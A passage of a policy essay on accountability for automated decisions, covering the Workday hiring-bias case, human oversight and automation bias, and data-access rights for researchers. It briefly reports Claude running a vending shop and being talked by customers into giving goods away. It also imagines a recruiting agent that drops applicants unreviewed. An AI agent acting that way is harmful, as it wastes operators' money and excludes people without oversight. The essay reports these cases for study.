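In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the case as a collective action. It found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday objected that the tools' effects could differ between employers, but the court did not accept this as a reason to keep the claims separate (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software.

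On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that applicants outside California could pursue claims under California law because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there. Claims Journal reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

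In November 2026, after more than 15,000 people had joined the age discrimination claim, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. The company's arguments, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), rely on the number of parties involved. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features using different training data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Workday had earlier told the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) that customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features.

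Two of Workday's factual points could hurt the applicants' case more. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If so, something other than the software may explain many of the rejections. But applicants' accounts are a weak basis for comparing rejection rates, and applicants cannot see whether a feature scored them.

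Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, when some of the rejections will be almost ten years old. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it was the employers' agent. Even if Mobley wins, the employers can still be held responsible, because the agent theory would make Workday responsible alongside them. Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

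### When the operator builds on a general-purpose model

Workday designed its software for hiring. An employer that instead uses a general-purpose model to rank CVs may legally become the developer of a hiring tool, while knowing much less about the model than a developer normally would. The company that made the model knows a great deal about it but may not know that anyone is using it to rank applicants. No specialist firm is involved to test the model for bias in that use.

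Lin's 2024 order does not settle who would be responsible for such a tool. The model's maker resembles the spreadsheet company because it sold a general product and nobody asked it to take on hiring. But unlike a spreadsheet, the model helps determine who gets an interview. A court would have to decide whether an employer can delegate hiring to a company that never agreed to do it.

AI agents make responsibility harder to assign because they take many steps between human decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with improved models, did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were small but are hard to assign,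 because the company that built the model, the people who set up the shop and the customers who talked it into bargains all contributed.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's disclosure duties do not solve the many-hands problem for agents. One reason is that a developer can describe how an agent behaved in tests but cannot list what it will do with a particular employer's email account, calendar and applicants.

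An employer might tell an agent on Friday to find candidates for a job. Over the weekend, the agent searches profiles, writes to 200 people, drops those who are slow to reply and books six interviews. The people it drops include some who were slow because they were looking after children. On Monday the recruiter sees only the six names, and no one has had a chance to review the rejections.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that neither usual form of supervision is enough for AI agents. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. They want the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts to set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its logs and improve the rules for the next task. They argue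 that this party must answer for the outcome even if it was not at fault, because it had the opportunity to take precautions.

This gives the employer a clear duty, and the scheme helps to locate failures. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the weekend search, the employer might have forgotten to forbid the agent from dropping slow repliers (specification), or a technician might have entered the rule incorrectly (translation). The agent might have broken a correct rule (compliance), which would suggest that the fault lay with whoever built it, or nobody might have read the log on Monday (inspection).

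An employer can only write rules against failures it can imagine, so its rules are again limited by what it knows. The developer may have seen the agent drop people who reply slowly at other companies, but the employer has not. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that setting rules gives people an illusion of control.

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that a model's developer may rightly limit what the model can do, but that the operator should have the final say over each important action because the operator knows the local circumstances and bears the consequences. Wang says a developer with that final say would have "authority without consequence". Wang, who is affiliated with a company, uses this argument to recommend a particular system for recording and approving agents' actions.

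The argument applies well to an agent that pays invoices, because an operator that approves a bad payment loses its own money. It applies less well to hiring, where the applicant bears nearly all of the loss from a wrongful rejection. The employer bears some of the consequences if the applicant sues, but few applicants know enough to do so.

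## Can the person who uses the system catch its mistakes?

Much of the law on automated decisions relies on a reviewer noticing when an output is wrong. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks this reliance is misplaced. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made without a human, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others preserve officials' discretion to depart from an output, or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

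Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require. They follow wrong outputs and override right ones. He also thinks the policies legitimise bad systems. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by saying that an official makes the final decision, and so keep using a tool it might otherwise have had to fix or drop. When the tool does harm, the agency and developer can blame the official.

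The agency's answer would be good if officials could reliably correct the tool, so Green's argument depends on how many errors people catch in practice.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, apparently from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

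| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably don't apply directly to hospitals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions did not come from a working AI product. In addition, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. The table also does not show how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone.

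A later pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, made that comparison with a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's help. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

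The readers did better when the AI raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39% of those healthy images, compared with 21% when they worked alone. A false alarm marks a specific spot that the reader can check and dismiss, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. In the hiring case, a good applicant with a low score is like the missed cancer, because the recruiter has no particular reason to replay the recording unless something on the screen suggests that the transcript is garbled.

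### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the advice

Reviewers don't always defer to a machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment on hiring and lending run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used data that included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

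Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

The researchers told the professionals who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its advice as much as the other professionals followed the fair model's. Neither group followed its model's advice closely. When the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

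The generic model's bias still affected the results. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, those using the fair model favoured neither sex, and those using the generic model favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. So a recruiter can distrust a tool in general and still pass on its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many decisions.

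The way the experiment paid participants limits what we can learn from it about catching bias. Most would have earned more by always following whichever model they had, so they had no financial reason to look for discrimination. But employees may face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

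### One override in a hundred

The override rate is often the only figure available for a working public service. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics on the country's profiling of jobseekers showed that staff changed the computer's category in just under 1 in 100 cases. Staff were short of time and feared repercussions from supervisors. The category could greatly affect the support a jobseeker received, and about 30% were placed in a group to which job centres offered little help.

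Polish staff rarely overrode the profiling tool, but they did not seem to think it was almost always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The override rate may also understate the staff's influence. They had to match each jobseeker's answers to fixed options, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work, so their choice of option could affect the jobseeker's category without any recorded override.

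Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined the scoring rules rather than individual cases and found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*).

A high override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. Kentucky gives judges risk scores to use when they set bail. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the recommended lenient option for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. These overrides widened a racial gap.

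### When review adds more errors than it removes

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the system is wrong and on which outputs the reviewer overturns. For a yes-or-no decision, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Overturning a wrong output corrects it, and overturning a right one creates a new error. Out of *N* outputs, the reviewer therefore corrects *h* × *e* × *N* and spoils *f* × (1 − *e*) × *N*. The total number of errors falls only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled outputs, which means:

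*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

Suppose a hiring tool sorts 1,000 applicants into "invite" and "reject" and gets 100 of them wrong. The recruiter overturns 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 60 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 105. The recruiter was eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one (40% against 5%), but when a tool is right 90% of the time, that ratio has to exceed nine to reduce the total number of errors.

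The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Ratio *h*/*f* needed to break even | Most right outputs a reviewer can overturn, if they catch 40% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is one. If the system is right more than half the time, these overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

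A low override rate also limits how many of a system's mistakes reviewers can have corrected. If 10% of the categories assigned in Poland were wrong, a figure assumed here only for illustration, staff who changed just under 1% of categories corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrong ones, even if every change was right. Spanish police departed from VioGén's recommendation in 5% of cases, so at the same assumed error rate they could have corrected at most half of the wrong recommendations. Because the Polish system had three categories, a reviewer could also replace one wrong category with another.

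The formula counts every error equally, which may understate the reviewer's value. If wrongly rejecting a good applicant does twice as much harm as inviting a weak one, a recruiter who mainly corrects wrongful rejections could be worth having even though the total number of errors rises from 100 to 105. A total also doesn't show which group of applicants benefits.

### When people and machines do better together

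*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while the combination did better at creating content, such as text.

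The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached only 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to rely on the AI.

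This suggests giving reviewers the parts of a decision that they do better than the system. A recruiter who listens to a recording can hear that the transcript is wrong, but may be no better than the tool at predicting who will do well in the job. An employer could ask the recruiter to check transcripts and send garbled ones for a fresh assessment, without asking the recruiter to reconsider every score.

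The meta-analysis also applies a stricter test than oversight has to pass. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of oversight, in which a person takes over when the system fails, detects its errors, or achieves "synergy" with it, meaning that the two together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured synergy, but the AI Act requires only that oversight prevent or minimise risks. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy if the doctor stops a few disastrous recommendations.

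A case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, counts against Green's more pessimistic conclusions. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were affected. Staff had evidence besides the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

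The design of the screen can help too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Some of the 199 participants had to make their own decision first, for example, and others had to wait for the suggestion. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who were just given an explanation, but they still followed some. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so an employer that chooses software based on its recruiters' preferences may end up with a less effective version.

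The strongest recent evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, whose results Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published in 2025. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software rated each image for risk, and usually only the highest-risk images went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The AI group's radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, with 44% less reading work and almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial shows that a well-planned combination of software and radiologists can beat radiologists working alone, but it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

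### What a reviewer must be able to see and do

A reviewer who sees only a system's output can judge whether it looks plausible, but often can't tell whether it is right. The Allegheny staff could check the score against other information. In the hiring case, the recruiter needs the recording as well as the score and the transcript, because a garbled transcript may read like a poor answer.

Reviewers also benefit from knowing which outputs are doubtful. Suppose the tool in the earlier example can flag 200 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. If the recruiter reviews only those 200 and is as accurate as before, they correct 24 errors and add 7. The total number of errors falls from 100 to 83, whereas it rose when the same recruiter reviewed everything. Because 30% of the flagged outputs are wrong, the ratio needed to break even drops to 2.3.

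This works only if the flags are reliable. The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores, but warns that they often can't assess the limits of their own abilities. A hiring tool could assign high confidence to a score because it detects nothing unusual in the garbled transcript. A separate measure of audio quality might then be more useful than the tool's confidence score. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit across experiments from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation, so an employer shouldn't assume that displaying a confidence score will help.

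The time available for each case limits what a reviewer can catch. A recruiter with 300 files and four hours has 48 seconds for each, which isn't enough to watch a ten-minute interview. Warnings also take time. In Chen's mammography study, readers took 25 seconds over a case with no marks from the AI and 34 seconds over one with four or more. If an employer adds warnings without reducing the caseload, recruiters may start to skip them.

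Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. An official who follows a wrong score can usually defend the decision by citing the system, while one who overrides a correct score has to explain why. To offset this, a manager could ask for reasons in a sample of both accepted and overridden cases. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests reducing automation bias by making users feel accountable for their own decisions. But this could make reviewers more afraid to override the system if managers question only overrides, as the Polish staff expected.

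The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been correct. Recruiters have the same problem with applicants they reject, although they do see how the people they hire turn out. An employer could give them some feedback by having a second person assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the system's score.

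### Testing whether review works

An operator that has provided all of this still doesn't know whether its reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor might check this. With a checklist, the auditor confirms, for example, that the system has a stop button and that the reviewer has been trained and knows about automation bias. With an experiment, researchers watch reviewers use the system for a set period and record whether the reviewers notice and correct wrong outputs.

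A small company can complete a checklist cheaply, without hiring a psychologist. But an employer could tick the box on automation bias after showing its recruiters a few slides, and the Joint Research Centre's participants followed a biased model even after the researchers had warned them about it. It is also hard to decide what a checklist should cover beyond the stop button and the training, since it could also specify the reviewer's skills or the length of their shifts.

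Experiments measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, but they require expertise and many hours of reviewers' time. The results may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and running an experiment only where it gives no clear answer. This would save money, but an employer with perfect paperwork could pass the checklist even if its recruiters approve everything.

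Airport security uses an easier kind of experiment. Software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice them. An employer could similarly add old interviews to a recruiter's queue, some with transcripts it knows are wrong and others with transcripts it knows are right. It could then estimate both *h* and *f* from the recruiter's decisions without affecting any applicant. The employer would have to keep the planted errors rare, because people miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find. A test in which a third of the transcripts are wrong would probably overestimate how well the recruiter catches mistakes.

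Planted cases work for transcripts because anyone can compare a transcript with the recording. It is harder to check whether an applicant deserved a score of 41. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the "true" outcome is often unsettled, especially on questions of fairness, which makes it hard to establish that a machine has misled a reviewer. In such cases, an auditor can test whether reviewers notice specific faults, such as bad audio or a missing document, but not whether their judgement is correct overall.

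Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an operator can always justify its choices afterwards. Green would require a government agency to justify using a system at all, and to show evidence that the planned human review works, before adopting it. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. This would be expensive for a small agency, and a test before launch can't predict how staff will behave after two years of routine. But an agency could no longer cite human review as a safeguard without first checking that its staff can do it.

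## What can affected people, journalists and researchers find out?

A rejected applicant who got the hiring tool's transcript could see that it was garbled, but not whether the tool also garbles other non-native speakers' transcripts. Journalists and researchers can look for that pattern, but they have no contract with the developer or the employer, so they have to get their data some other way.

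### Asking for your own data

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data and obtain a copy. The first copy is free, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. In the hiring case, the applicant could ask for the recording, the transcript and the score, which would be enough to expose a garbled transcript.

The same article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least where Article 22 applies. If a recruiter really considered the application, the applicant may therefore have no right to an explanation, but still has the right to a copy of their data.

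An Austrian dispute over a phone contract showed how little a company might explain about an automated decision. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought CK had already received enough information. She went back to court, and the judges asked the EU's Court of Justice how much the company had to tell her.

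In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. An employer might similarly tell an applicant that mentioning two years' relevant experience would have raised their score from 41 to 55.

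The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

CK still could not check everything herself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. With that list, she could have tested whether the company scored people as it claimed. The Court did not make the list part of the explanation, and other people's data would have to go to the authority or court first. Someone who suspects an explanation is false may therefore depend on an official to find out.

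### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston used the US Constitution to challenge scores calculated by a secret method. The Constitution requires a public body to follow a fair procedure, known as due process, before it takes away a job in which an employee has a protected interest. From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers using EVAAS, a statistical system that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Even the district could not see how the calculation worked (Education Week, 2017).

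The scores mattered because student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith explained why teachers could not check their scores. The school district did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would. A teacher's own records would not have been enough, because each score depended on data about other teachers' students. The school district had told staff that correcting one score would require paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

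Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith agreed that teachers also needed a chance to test their scores, but he did not think SAS should have to publish its code. He wrote that if a public agency makes such important decisions using secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact.

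The ruling came before trial, and only the claim about fair procedure survived. Smith rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reprinted by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers expected the agreement to end such dismissals, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet that standard. A private employer owes applicants no constitutional due process, so the fair-procedure argument would not help in the hiring case.

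People can learn about more than their own case by pooling the files they receive. In 2018, two German non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, asked people to request their credit files from SCHUFA and donate them. Journalists who analysed more than 2,000 of these files found people with poor scores about whom SCHUFA held no negative information. Because the files came from volunteers, they could show that such cases existed but not how common they were.

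### Public records and the COMPAS dispute

Journalists may be able to use public records laws to get the results of a system that a public agency uses. COMPAS, developed by a company then called Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 18,000 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They didn't have the formula, but they matched names and dates of birth to criminal records and checked who faced new charges within two years.

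ProPublica found that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. Northpointe replied that defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups, and ProPublica's figures supported this.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
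| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) how both sides could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then:

*c* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

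Suppose a tool flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the people who don't reoffend. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them and 160 of the 600 others, so it wrongly flags about 27% of the people who don't reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who won't reoffend is more likely to get one in the first group.

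When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise all three of these measures. Someone has to decide which matters most, and they can't do that from the records alone. The records also count new charges rather than new crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more.

The journalists could still find out more than a defendant could. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, even though the defendant could not see how the company had calculated it. The court's condition was that the score must not determine the sentence.

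### Invented users and invented applicants

Private companies are generally outside public records laws, so investigators often pose as customers. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran 1,000 automated browsers, half with Google's gender setting at male and half at female. The browsers all visited job sites and then a news site, where the researchers recorded the ads. Google showed an ad for a coaching service for highly paid executives 1,852 times to the browsers set to male and 318 times to those set to female.

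The browsers were otherwise alike and the researchers assigned gender at random, so the gender setting very probably caused the difference in ads. But the researchers could not tell who was responsible. The advertiser might have chosen to target men, Google's software might have learned that men clicked more often, or other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service to show ads to women.

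Journalists have tested interview software in a similar way. For a 2021 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann tried two tools, MyInterview and Curious Thing. Schellmann answered the questions by reading out a German Wikipedia article. MyInterview transcribed this as nonsensical English and rated her a 73% match for the job. Curious Thing scored her English six out of nine. A single test like this can show that a tool can fail, but measuring how often it marks down non-native speakers would take many paired recordings of the same answers in different accents.

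Invented users may also behave differently from real ones. Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people stronger evidence about an online feed, partly because the company under investigation can less easily attack the method. But donors differ from each other in many ways, so it is harder to isolate what caused a result than it is with invented users.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Investigators can find out more if they have the system itself. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, filed freedom of information requests for the model and obtained the model file, its source code, technical manuals and training data covering 12,707 past investigations. It published the results with *WIRED* as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).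 Agencies elsewhere in Europe refused comparable requests, often arguing that disclosure would help people cheat.

The reporters had the model file, so they could calculate scores themselves. They changed one characteristic at a time for an invented recipient and kept the other 314 inputs the same. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. ProPublica could not have done this with COMPAS, because the Broward County records contained scores only for real people, who differed from one another in many ways.

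The code revealed a fault that a list of scores probably would not have. Caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, but the model used only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, so the reporters could not use it to calculate exactly how often the model flagged women among all recipients. The files also did not show how investigators treated the people they visited, and the reporters had to learn that from interviews. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after an external audit criticised it, so the reporters' explanation of what had gone wrong came too late to help the people the city had investigated.

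### Researchers' right to data under the Digital Services Act

All these routes depend on luck, persistence or a company's tolerance. Social media researchers used to rely on tools that companies offered voluntarily, until Twitter (now X) withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to this data.

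| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests who can protect the data | The same, but they must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge |
| Whom they ask | The platform | A national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data |
| What they can get | What users can see, such as posts and likes, in real time where possible | Data held by the company, if necessary and proportionate to the project |
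| Since when | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under either route, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and fundamental rights. Researchers on the second route can also ask for data to assess whether a platform's countermeasures work.

The process for requesting internal data was seven months old on 20 May 2026. By then, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official quoted by Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.

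Platforms have resisted the older route. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. A committee of the US House of Representatives later published the decision, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its contents. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time. X steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which gave equivalent data to anyone willing to pay $5,000 or more a month.

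X had also read the law narrowly, turning down researchers outside the EU and wanting projects to concern EU risks "directly and exclusively". The Commission rejected both conditions, so an American who studies election interference worldwide can qualify if the work helps explain risks to EU elections. The Commission also held that researchers don't need to belong to an institution to get public data.

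In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to scrape (automatically collect) public data. X has six months to do this and must then submit an external audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had considered the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient. Elon Musk is still trying to overturn the fine, and the US government is joining him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

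The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). On 30 November 2026, it made legally binding a set of promises by Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, so they do not address the complaint about researchers' access (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

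Article 40 covers few of the systems that decide about individuals. It applies to services that the Commission has designated because about a tenth of the EU's population uses them each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists LinkedIn among the companies covered and notes that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. A researcher could ask for data on whether LinkedIn recommends different jobs to men and women, but would have no right under Article 40 to data from the interview tool, SCHUFA or a city's welfare model.

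### Lawsuits, bans and safe harbours

Researchers who collect data without permission often break a website's terms of service, which commonly forbid scraping and false accounts. In the United States, they long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to use invented profiles to test job sites for discrimination asked a court whether this would be a crime. The judge held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the act.

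Companies can still sue. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit critical of X's moderation, partly over scraping. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A small organisation may drop a project to avoid such a case. AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram in 2021 after what it regarded as a threat from Facebook, even though volunteers had agreed to share what they saw in their feeds.

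EU law now offers some protection to researchers who scrape platforms. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission's decision on X treats a contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers as a breach of Article 40, and such researchers do not need to ask permission first. But a platform that detects the scraping may block them until they show that they are eligible. The protection covers only public data on the largest platforms.

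A safe harbour would protect researchers more generally, if they follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask the developers of general-purpose AI models not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. They also ask developers not to suspend researchers' accounts, because a company can stop a study that way without going to court. Somebody must then distinguish researchers from people who misuse a model and claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let independent bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance or set up a fair appeals process for those who lose access.

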